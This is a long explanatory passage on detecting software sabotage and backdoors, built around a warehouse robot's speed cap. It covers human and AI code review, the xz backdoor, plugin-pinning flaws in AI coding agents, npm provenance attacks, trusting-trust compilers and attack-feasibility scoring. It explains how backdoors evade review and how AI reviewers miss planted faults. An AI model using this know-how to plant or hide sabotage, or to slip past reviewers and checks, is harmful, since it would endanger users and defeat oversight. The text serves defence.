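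In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether better instructions help reviewers. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. After a database error, the code wrote the user's password to a log file. It also used MD5, a method of scrambling passwords that attackers have long been able to break.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
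|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference, and the checklists added no significant benefit. The one person who found the password in the log without being asked to look worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

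The participants were online volunteers reading short pieces of unfamiliar code, and nobody had designed the faults to deceive them. Reviewers at a company know their code better but have more of it to review, and a saboteur would choose a fault that is hard to see. The exact percentages therefore won't hold for company reviewers, but the gap between the first row and the others probably will, which makes the many approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company look less reassuring.

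The robot's manufacturer could use this result with very little effort. It could ask the reviewer of a change to the speed cap to find a speed and a distance that would let the robot pass a person at more than 0.5 m/s, instead of asking whether the change looks all right.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models don't get tired, and companies increasingly use them to review code that people can't keep up with. In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), GPT-4o found only about 56% of the vulnerabilities in a set of source code. Newer models did better a year later but still needed a person to check their findings. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *CyberDual* that three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 vulnerabilities that AI models had planted in open-source libraries. A reviewer from a second company caught about two thirds of the vulnerabilities that a Claude reviewer missed.

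Those reviewers knew which type of fault to look for, and the same knowledge helped the human volunteers. Reviewers looking for real bugs don't have that hint. Claude reviews every proposed code change at Anthropic, and the company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That share is much lower, but these bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so they were probably harder to find than average.

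Older scanners, which search code for known insecure patterns, are a poor substitute. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular scanners with human judgements of 1,080 samples of AI-written code. Semgrep was right about 65% of the time and CodeQL about 61%. Since 61% of the samples were secure, a tool that labelled every sample secure would have done as well as CodeQL. If the figures cover all the samples, CodeQL detected only about a quarter of the insecure ones.

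An outside inspector may have only the compiled program, which is harder to review than source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers planted backdoors in open-source network software, compiled it, and asked AI agents to find them. They did little to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in their first results, found 49%. The models falsely reported a problem in clean programs 28% of the time.

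Opus 4.6 found the exact function where one program ran commands that arrived over the network, but it treated this as a normal feature and did not check where the commands came from. It identified the behaviour roughly correctly but misjudged the intent. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake and described in detail a backdoor that did not exist.

Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* include two models with a similar hit rate and fewer false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% and flagged no clean programs at its highest effort setting, but found only 9% of the backdoors in another listed run without that setting.

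The test has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs, so zero false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. The same limitation applies to the results for scanners that look for backdoored models.

All these models are also out of date. Judging by its SRE-Bench results, GPT-6 Astra would probably find more of the backdoors, but those results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a program that has none.

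### Unreadable code as a warning sign

Unreadable code is an obvious warning sign, since few honest authors need to hide what their code does. A detector can look for it without understanding the program, for instance by counting meaningless names and very long lines, or by searching for random-looking text and instructions that unpack and run more code.

How much such a warning is worth depends on how rare malicious code is. Suppose that 1 package in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector flags 95% of the malicious packages and 2% of the honest ones. (The numbers are invented, and rather kind to the detector.) For a million packages, this gives:

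| | Packages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 19,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,093 |

Only 95 of the 20,093 flagged packages are malicious, or about 0.5%. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes about 5,000 hours, or 53 hours for every malicious package found. In general, if p is the share of packages that are malicious, h the detector's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

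share of flagged packages that are malicious = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

A flagged package is 47 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random, so flagged packages are a sensible place to start looking. A flag is still very weak evidence against any particular author.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than raising the hit rate. Even if the detector caught all 100 malicious packages, only 0.5% of the packages it flagged would be malicious, because nearly all the flags come from honest packages. Grabowski and colleagues say a practical tool needs a false alarm rate below 0.001%. At 0.001%, the detector would flag about 10 honest packages along with the 95 malicious ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's hit rate of 49% and false alarm rate of 17%, only about one flagged package in 3,500 would be malicious.

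One remedy is to run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. With the same rates and independent errors, a second detector would raise the share of flagged packages that are malicious from 0.5% to 18%, and a third would raise it to 91%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because two detectors that both react to unreadable code will flag the same minified packages. The second detector therefore adds much less than these figures suggest.

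Reviewers learn more by checking whether unreadable code is unusual for that package. Many legitimate packages are minified, but few stay readable for years and then add a block that nobody can follow. If only 1 legitimate package in 5,000 did that, and the check still flagged 95% of malicious ones, about a third of the flagged packages would be malicious. This check would have missed the tampered Claude Code extension, because its main file was already minified.

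*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) proposes a way to filter out false alarms from AI models that search for vulnerabilities. Asking a model whether its finding is real doesn't work well, so the model has to provide evidence that an ordinary program can check. For example, testers place a secret string somewhere that no outsider should be able to reach. If the model returns the string, the vulnerability is real.

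The speed cap allows a similar check. An AI reviewer that reports a fault has to supply a speed and a distance, and a short program runs the cap on them. For −3.0 m/s at 1.5 m, the cap returns −3.0, which confirms the fault if the program ignores the sign when it compares the speed with 0.5. A false alarm then takes a fraction of a second to rule out instead of a reviewer's afternoon. However, the check doesn't catch faults that the AI reviewer misses, and some kinds of tampering are harder to test, such as code that sends a map to a competitor on one night of the year.

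### Refusing code that nobody can read

A manufacturer can avoid much of this arithmetic by refusing unreadable code whether or not it is malicious. Since 2018, Google's store for Chrome extensions has had a similar rule, which rejects obfuscated code but accepts minified code.

The rule's main advantage is that it shifts work from the reviewer to the supplier. A reviewer no longer has to find 95 malicious packages among 20,000, because each supplier has to deliver a readable version or lose the sale. Honest suppliers usually have one, but a saboteur has to put the change where a reviewer can read it.

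Some honest suppliers may refuse to share their source code, for example because they fear competitors, and a confidential inspection can usually resolve this concern. Others can't comply, such as a motor controller maker that bought part of its software in compiled form from a company that no longer exists. Learned models are unreadable by nature, so a strict rule would also exclude the person detector. The rule therefore makes most sense for the ordinary code between the model and the motors, which can overrule the model and is usually much smaller.

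Readability is also hard to define. Line counts and complexity scores don't help, as the one-line version of the speed cap showed. A better test might be to give a reviewer half an hour with the code and then ask what it is for and what it returns for a few awkward inputs, such as a missing distance or a negative speed. If the reviewer can't answer, the change goes back to its author.

AI tools can often turn obfuscated code into something readable, but a reviewer who relies on one would approve the tool's version while the robot runs the original. The two may behave differently on a rare input, which is where a backdoor would be.

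The bigger weakness is that readable code doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads it. The figures from the two kinds of study can be combined, though only as an illustration. If 68% of changes get a human review, and an unprompted reviewer has a 21% chance of finding the fault, a saboteur's change has a 14% chance of being found. That chance rises to 46% if a person reads every change and looks for safety problems. Adding an AI reviewer that catches 85% of faults would raise it to 92%, if the two reviewers made independent mistakes.

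On balance, the rule seems worth having for the speed cap and the code that feeds it, where a manufacturer can afford to have several people read every line. It can't afford that for the whole robot, so the rest needs checks that don't depend on understanding the code, such as comparing it with an approved version.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not require their code to be readable. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, guard against trusting its output too readily, and override or stop it. A warehouse supervisor with a good manual, a clear display and a stop button could probably do all this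 without seeing the speed cap's code.

The next article, the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers tampering. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and the speed cap is a modest example of a fail-safe. The phrase "third parties" fits an outsider who breaks into the update server better than it fits an engineer at the manufacturer who is authorised to edit the cap and deliberately writes 0.2.

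Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that fall under EU product safety law.

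If the Act treats the warehouse robot as high-risk at all, the later date would probably apply, because the person detector is part of a machine. A warehouse owner who wants an independent inspector to read the code for the speed cap would do better to require this in the purchase contract.

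## Checking integrity without understanding the code

An inspector who has read and approved the code for the robot's speed cap still doesn't know whether the robots in the warehouse run that version. Comparing the approved files with the ones on the robots can show this, and it works as well on obfuscated code as on clear code because it doesn't depend on what the code means. Inspectors can also check how the robots behave without looking at the code.

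### Hashes and signatures

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, called a hash. If somebody changes the cap's threshold from 2.0 to 0.2, about half of the hash's bits change. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The inspector can therefore hash the approved program and the one on a robot, and compare the two hashes instead of the full files.

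Checking a hash only helps if the correct hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't alter and somebody makes the comparison. In a 2021 incident that the security standard SLSA lists as an example, an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a script that customers of the software company Codecov downloaded. Codecov published the correct hash elsewhere, but about two months passed before a customer compared it with the hash of the downloaded script.

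With signatures, the robot does not need a trustworthy copy of each hash. The manufacturer signs the hash of every update, and the robot checks the signature with a public key it already has. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but that person may be a thief or a dishonest employee.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 a signature of this kind failed to protect xz, a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, told a security mailing list that two releases contained a backdoor. Most of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files, although no test in the first release used them. The line that activated the backdoor appeared only in the release archives, from which Linux distributions build their packages, so someone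 reading the repository would have found nothing that ran those files.

The activating script continued only on a common type of Linux computer and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package, which Freund thought was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once installed, the code interfered with how the SSH remote login service checks keys. Freund had not finished analysing it but expected it to let an attacker in without permission.

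Freund found the tampering because logins had become slow. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the altered library and 0.299 without it, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. The attacker had already tried to remove these errors in the second release. The disguised files and obfuscated script did not hide the half-second delay from Freund, who by his own account was not a security researcher. Few distributions had adopted the two releases by then, mostly in pre-release versions.

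Freund thought the person who committed the code was more likely to be involved than to have had their computer taken over, because they had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Liguori (2024), in *Re*, a reply on the same list, concluded that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and advised against trusting even older releases. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have shown the extra line, but such archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference was no reason for suspicion.

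### Pinning, and a pin that nobody checked

Pinning protects users against later changes to a package. A developer reviews one version and records its hash, and the installer should then accept only that version. But a pinned package also keeps its known bugs until somebody reviews a newer one.

Marketplaces for AI coding agents pin their plugins to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code in the version control system git. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which a security company published on 17 September 2026, describes how this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it.

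The loophole in three of them came from how git handles names. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that git lets developers give a branch (a line of development whose contents can change) almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. When a branch and a snapshot share a name, git uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code, and the agent would report that it had successfully installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result. One line of code fixes the problem by checking which snapshot is on the disk and stopping unless it matches the pin.

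Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically, so the substitution could reach existing users without a click. It failed on GitHub, which rejects such branch names, but some other hosts allow them. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), AIR told the companies about the flaw in June. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by publication, Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. AIR sells protection for agent plugins and has an interest in making the flaw sound serious, but the two patches confirm that it was real.

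The robot could have the same flaw. If its update program requests "version 4.2, approved" and installs whatever the server sends under that label, the approval gives no protection. The program has to hash the installed file and compare the result with the hash of the approved version.

### Provenance

A signature or a pin identifies a file without recording how somebody made it. Provenance is a verifiable record of where software came from and how it was built. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines what such a record should contain, including who built the software, by what process and from what source. The user then compares the record with what it should be for that package. SLSA's *Build* distinguishes three levels:

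- At level 1 a record exists, but forging it is trivial.
- At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
- At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach, which protects against tampering during the build.

Three incidents in 2026 involved malicious or hijackable packages on npm, the main package index for JavaScript, and in each case the package's provenance was or would have been valid. GitHub, which owns npm, had promised in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that every package published through its newer publishing system would give users "cryptographic proof of its source and build environment".

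On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of the TanStack project, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how they first got a misconfigured workflow to run their code with the project's rights. That code altered a store of shared files that the release build later used, and the attackers then took the publishing token from inside that build. The files' provenance listed the correct repository, workflow and branch because the genuine build system had produced it.

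Some reports said that the packages had met SLSA level 3. SLSA replies that npm's provenance achieves only level 2 and that a level 3 service would have blocked the altered store. SLSA is defending its own standard, but the reply is fair because level 3 requires isolation between builds. Both release runs ended with an error and packages appeared anyway, so a much simpler check, an alarm for that combination, could also have revealed the attack within minutes.

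In September, someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to publish a malicious release of a package called dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker put the malicious code into the repository itself, where it took up one line in a 99 KB file. Isolation would not have helped, because the build service worked correctly and the code it built was already malicious. CloudSEK, the company that investigated, noted that provenance shows where a package was built but not whether its source code can be trusted.

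The third case shows that a repository's name is not enough to identify a package's source. In npm's trusted publishing system, a maintainer specifies which GitHub repository may publish a package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm recorded the repository's name but did not check its permanent number. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, anybody could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package. Those versions would carry valid provenance identifying the attacker's repository, and a user who compared only repository names would not notice the change.

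Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. It tried the attack only on its own package, and nobody knows whether anyone else has used the attack. GitHub (2026) had described the same danger in April for tokens that give access to cloud services, and had added permanent numbers to those tokens. Bloom reported the npm flaw in June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October.

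Bloom also estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer at the organisations it monitors, usually without anybody reviewing them, so automatic checks may be the only ones these packages get. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom blocked one customer's agent as it tried to install an affected package.

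Provenance shows that a package is what its author's account and build system released, but not whether the author was honest or whether somebody else was using the account. It still makes sabotage harder. If the xz releases had needed a record showing that they came from the repository alone, the attacker would have had to put the activating line in the repository, where other people could see it.

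### Rebuilding the program

A user who doesn't trust the build system can ask someone else to build the same source on separate machines and compare the two resulting files bit by bit. If one build system adds something, the files differ. The altered store in the TanStack attack, for instance, would not have reached an outside builder.

The comparison needs a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file. Many build tools insert the time or a folder name into the file, so two builds made a minute apart don't match even when nobody has tampered with them. Developers have to remove these differences first. The source must also be free of tampering. Two people who built Debian packages from the same backdoored xz release archive could have produced identical files that both contained the backdoor.

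Reproducible builds are particularly useful for obfuscated software. Suppose the robots' manufacturer gives an inspector the readable source, the obfuscator and the random seed that the obfuscator used. The inspector can then obfuscate and compile the source again and compare the result with the program on the robots. A match shows that the unreadable program came from the readable source, without anyone having to decipher it. But the inspector has to trust the obfuscator and the compiler, either of which could have added code that isn't in the source.

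### A fault in the compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how serious that last possibility is. The compiler for the programming language C is written in C, so people build each new version with an older one. Thompson made two changes to the compiler. The first made it add a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The second made it add both changes to any new version of the compiler it compiled.

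Thompson built the altered compiler once and then deleted the changes from its source. The source was now clean, but every compiler built from it with the existing one was still corrupt. A reproducible build would not have exposed the change, because an outside builder with the same compiler would have obtained an identical file. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code.

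In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) reports that Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Wheeler's defense, based on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998, uses a second compiler from a different origin. Here, A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code, and T is the second compiler.

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the compiler can't reproduce itself, and a mismatch later on would prove nothing.
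2. Compile s with T, and call the result B. T translates differently from A, so B's instructions look different. But B comes from the same source and should behave as an honest A would.
3. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If c(s, X) stands for the result of compiling s with compiler X, the test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A

An untampered A passes because A and B are translations of the same program, so they must give the same output for the same input. Step 1 showed that A turns s into A, so B must too. If A contains Thompson's changes, B doesn't, because T has no code to insert them. C is then clean and differs from A.

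T may be slow, or even malicious, as long as it doesn't interfere with this compilation. To pass the test, an adversary would have had to put the same hidden change into T, and a defender can repeat the test with other compilers that the adversary didn't expect. The computer that makes the final comparison must also be trustworthy.

A match proves that A corresponds to s, but someone still has to read s. The robot's manufacturer could then use the verified compiler to build its obfuscator from source, and use both to build the robots' software.

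### Learned models and running software

A supplier can sign a learned model the same way it signs a program, by hashing the file of weights and signing the hash. If the robot checks the signature before it loads the person detector, it will reject a file that someone altered or swapped on the way. The check won't catch a backdoor that the supplier planted during training, such as those Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because the supplier signs the file after training.

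Rebuilding helps much less with models than with programs. Training adds up enormous numbers of rounded values on many processors at once, and the order of the additions, which can vary between runs, affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences grow over millions of steps, so two training runs usually end with different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and a second run of a large model would cost as much as the first. A signed record of the training data is still useful, because if someone later discovers poisoned pictures in a public collection, the manufacturer can look up which detectors were trained on that collection.

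Remote attestation checks what a machine has loaded since it was switched on. As the robot starts, a security chip receives the hash of each program before that program runs and adds it to a running total:

new total = hash(old total, hash of the next program)

The chip keeps a running total that records each program the robot loads. Software can add to this total but can't undo earlier additions, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading. The manufacturer's server sends the robot a random number, the chip signs that number together with the total, and the server compares the total with the one for approved software. The random number stops a corrupted robot from reusing an old answer.

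The chip's total covers programs as they load, so it misses any changes made to them in memory afterwards. Fast16 changed simulation software this way. Attestation might have recorded fast16's driver, if the total included drivers, but the simulation program itself would have looked clean. Attestation can also miss a wrong setting. A motor controller with the wrong wheel radius passes unless the total includes the file that holds the radius.

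For the robot, the useful check depends on where somebody changes the threshold to 0.2 m:

| Where the change happens | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| On the update server, without the signing key | Signature |
| In the build system | Independent rebuild |
| In a compiler that every builder uses | Diverse double-compiling |
| On one robot's disk, after installation | Attestation |
| In the source, by an authorised engineer | None of these |

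### Recalculating the limit on separate hardware

Checks on behaviour can catch the engineer in the last row. One such check is to repeat a calculation on a computer that the saboteur can't reach, unlike the neighbouring computers that fast16 infected.

The robot could have a second controller from another supplier, with its own scanner, software and update channel. If the first controller has a threshold of 0.2 m, their outputs will differ as soon as somebody stands 1.5 m away, and nobody has to read either program to detect the difference.

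Controllers that haven't been tampered with sometimes disagree too. If their scans are 50 ms apart, a robot moving at 2.0 m/s travels 10 cm between them, so one controller may measure a person at 2.05 m and allow full speed while the other measures 1.95 m and allows 0.5 m/s. The robot can use the lower limit. A saboteur then has to corrupt both controllers to make the robot go too fast, but only one to slow it down unnecessarily.

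With three controllers, the robot can use the middle value. If they report a person at 1.8, 1.9 and 6.0 m, it uses 1.9 m, and a single corrupt controller cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. None of this helps if all the suppliers work from the same faulty specification. If it doesn't cover reversing, all three controllers may let the robot reverse into someone at 3 m/s.

### A limit outside the suspect code

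A second controller repeats the cap's work, but a simpler device can just prevent the worst outcome. Suppose a small separate circuit measures the robot's speed v and the distance d to whatever is in front of it, and cuts the motor power and applies the emergency brakes if

d < v²/5 + 0.1v + 0.2

The first term is the braking distance at 2.5 m/s², the second allows 0.1 seconds for the circuit to react, and the third adds a 20 cm margin (all invented values). At 2.0 m/s the circuit acts at 1.2 m, and at 0.5 m/s it acts at 0.3 m.

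A robot with the correct cap starts slowing down 2 m from a person, so the circuit stays idle until the robot is within 0.3 m. With the altered cap, the robot is still moving at 2.0 m/s when it is 1.2 m away. The circuit then stops it 20 cm from the person, and after a few emergency stops the staff will ask why they keep happening. The calculation assumes the person stands still. The robot needs 0.9 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.26 m in that time, so a circuit meant for busy aisles would have to act much earlier.

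The circuit must have its own sensors. If it took its speed from the motor controller with the halved wheel radius, it would read 1.0 m/s when the robot was moving at 2.0 m/s, and brake at 0.5 m, which is too late. The circuit is also safest without an update channel, because no remote attacker can then change its rule. The manufacturer can't correct a mistake remotely either, which is a good reason to keep the rule to one line.

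### Measuring the robot from outside

The warehouse can also time the robot with equipment the robot's software can't influence. A dummy and two light barriers 20 cm apart are enough to check the speed cap. The dummy stands half a metre to the side of the robot's path, and the barriers cross the path just before the dummy, where a robot with the correct cap has already slowed down. A robot takes 0.4 seconds to travel between the barriers at 0.5 m/s and 0.1 seconds at 2.0 m/s. Freund's timing of logins worked in much the same way.

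A saboteur who expects the test can write code that recognises it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and behaved differently on the road, until researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving. The warehouse should likewise take measurements during normal work and without notice. If the altered code misbehaves on a share q of passes, the chance that n random measurements include at least one of them is

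1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, sixty measurements have a 95% chance of catching the misbehavior at least once. Occasional measurements would almost always miss code that misbehaves on only one night of the year, so the barriers would have to stay in the aisle permanently to catch it.

### Stopping safely

When a check fails, the robot must be able to reach a safe state without relying on the suspect code. A relay that cuts the motor power is better than sending the control program a stop command. Spring-loaded brakes that need power to open engage even if every computer on the robot has failed. Stopping works as a fallback for a warehouse robot, except on a ramp or in front of a fire exit. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a second system that can keep flying it.

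False alarms can make this check unusable. A robot that compares its controllers 20 times a second for 16 hours a day makes 1.15 million comparisons. If one comparison in a million gave a false alarm, a fleet of 50 robots would stop needlessly about 58 times a day, and somebody would soon switch the check off. Waiting for three disagreements in a row would remove nearly all of these stops if the errors were independent, but it would delay real stops by 0.1 seconds, during which a robot at full speed travels 20 cm. Glare on a scanner can last much longer than 0.1 seconds, so some false stops would remain.

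A saboteur can also exploit the fallback by corrupting one controller so that the controllers' outputs never match and every robot stops. The staff would notice at once and nobody would get hurt. But there would be pressure to get the robots moving again, so the warehouse's owner should decide beforehand who may override the check and how fast the robots may then drive.

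## How defenders rate the risk

The manufacturer of the warehouse robot can't afford every check on every part. To decide where to spend its money, it has to compare very different attacks, such as patching the obfuscated code that caps the robot's speed and poisoning the pictures used to train its person detector. A risk assessment makes these attacks comparable, usually by giving each one a score. A score that counts obfuscation as protection goes out of date once attackers can undo the obfuscation.

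### From assets to a review date

Car makers use ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and UN rules make a risk assessment a condition for approving new types of vehicle. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, explain the standard's steps and example scales. A warehouse robot isn't a road vehicle, but its manufacturer could follow much the same procedure:

1. List the assets and the harms. One asset is the distance threshold in the speed cap, and the harm is a robot that hits someone at 2.0 m/s.
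2. Trace the attack paths. For example, somebody gets a copy of the software, finds the threshold, writes a patch and installs it on a robot.
3. Rate how feasible each path is, from very low to high.
4. Rate the impact of each harm, from negligible to severe.
5. Combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.
6. Set a date for reviewing the result.

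(The standard rates impact before it traces the paths, which makes no difference to the outcome.)

Breier and Hou warn against confusing a technique with a harm. Deobfuscating the code doesn't belong in a list of harms, because its importance depends on what the person does next. Even a sophisticated attack has a low impact if it only changes the colour of a robot's status light.

Several paths can lead to the same harm, and the standard's example bases the rating on the most feasible one. Suppose the robot also has a service menu where technicians can set the threshold after entering a four-digit PIN. A saboteur who knows the PIN doesn't need to read the obfuscated code, so better obfuscation wouldn't lower the risk. The manufacturer has to secure the menu first and then rate the remaining paths again. Similarly, Breier and Hou advise against paying for specialist tests of a chip's encryption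 while anybody can read the key through an open debug port.

### Points for an attack

The standard's most detailed way of rating feasibility comes from the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for testing the security of IT products. Assessors give an attack points for each of five factors and add them up. The car standard's example values are:

| Factor | Points |
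|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

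A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives the same bands.

In Common Criteria, elapsed time covers all the work from finding a weakness to carrying out the attack. It defines restricted knowledge as information the developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. An easy window means the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. Standard equipment includes anything people can readily download.

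The two schemes label their totals in opposite ways. Common Criteria labels describe how capable the attacker has to be, so a total of 27 is "beyond high". The car standard's labels describe how easy the attack is, so the same total is "very low". A total of 11 is "enhanced-basic" under Common Criteria and "high" under the car standard. Anyone comparing a certificate with a car maker's assessment needs to know which scheme a "high" comes from.

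### The same robot, rated twice

Suppose an outsider wants to patch the robot's speed cap. The job takes an expert reverse engineer (6), who uses the service documents that the manufacturer gives to repair companies under a non-disclosure agreement (3). The expert needs the robot for less than a day (1) and works with free analysis tools (0). That makes 10 points before anyone counts the time:

| Time for the whole attack | Total and rating, car standard | Total and rating, Common Criteria |
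|---|---|---|
| Up to a day | 10, high | 10, enhanced-basic |
| Up to a week | 11, high | 11, enhanced-basic |
| Up to a month | 14, medium | 14, moderate |
| Up to two months | 27, very low | 17, moderate |
| Up to six months | 27, very low | 27, beyond high |

If the manufacturer believes that its obfuscation will occupy the expert for six months, the total is 27 and the feasibility is very low. If better analysis tools later let the same expert finish within a week, the total drops to 11 and the feasibility becomes high, even though the robot is unchanged.

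A smaller improvement is enough to lower the rating. Tools that make a six-month attack six times as fast would cut it to one month and bring the rating down to medium. For a three-month attack, a threefold speedup would be enough. On small programs, the best AI agents have already been four to seven times as fast as the best human analysts.

The car standard's example scale exaggerates the change because it has no step between one month and six. An attack that takes five weeks gets the same 17 points for time as one that takes half a year. Common Criteria gives the five-week attack 7 points for time, which makes its total from all factors 17. A manufacturer using the car standard's scale can therefore get a very low attack-feasibility rating with obfuscation that lasts barely more than a month.

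Better tools also reduce the other factors. If an AI agent lets a proficient person do the expert's job in a week, the total is 8. Once someone sells a finished patch online, a layman can install it in an afternoon with no inside knowledge, which makes the total 1.

### Credit for obscurity

This drop also happens as soon as somebody publishes an attack, even if tools haven't improved. Breier and Hou calculate it for a chip that checks a car's software when the car starts. An electromagnetic pulse at the right moment can make the chip accept altered software. The first attacker may need months to find the right position and timing, which gives a total of 27. Someone following the published procedure needs about a week, which gives a total of 11. If the car is harder to access, that second total rises to 15 or 21, so the same attack can get any of the four ratings.

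Breier and Hou therefore want assessors to rate the follower, because vehicles stay in service for well over a decade and attack methods spread. They also give no credit for a chip's resistance until there is evidence for it. For instance, if the possible harm is serious and an attack would affect a whole fleet, they require test results that the assessors can examine rather than just a description of the protection. They mention a countermeasure that shuffled the order of a chip's operations to hide its secrets, but leaked information while generating that order.

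Another of their principles is that "Obscurity is not rated as resistance". An assessor should treat knowledge of the target as public unless there is evidence that attackers need controlled information and can't extract it from a unit they have bought. For the robot, this removes the 3 points for the service documents, because those points depended on every repair company keeping the documents to itself. The six-month attack then totals 24, which is rated low rather than very low.

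These rules are for attacks on hardware, but they would suit obfuscated software at least as well. Under them, the manufacturer couldn't claim 17 points for its obfuscator just because the supplier promises strong protection in its brochure.

In one of Breier and Hou's examples, which resembles the robot's speed cap, a car's owner changes the setting of its speed limiter through a similar attack on the password check that protects it. The owner has unlimited access, so the total is 11 and the feasibility is high. Driving without the limiter endangers other people, but owners are easy to overlook as attackers because the standard rates harm to road users and an owner seems to be the victim. In the warehouse, a manager who wants more crates moved per hour may have a stronger motive to lift the cap than any saboteur, and the workers would bear the risk.

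The standard also offers two simpler ways to rate feasibility, and both would miss this attack. One looks only at the route, and rates anything that needs physical access as very low. The other multiplies four numbers:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the route, C for the attack's complexity, P for the access rights it needs, and U for whether a user has to take part. For an attack that needs physical access, V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 is rated very low. Breier and Hou looked at ten published attacks on car components, all of which needed physical access to the hardware. Both methods would have rated these attacks very low, although all ten succeeded.

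### Impact, and how long a fault stays hidden

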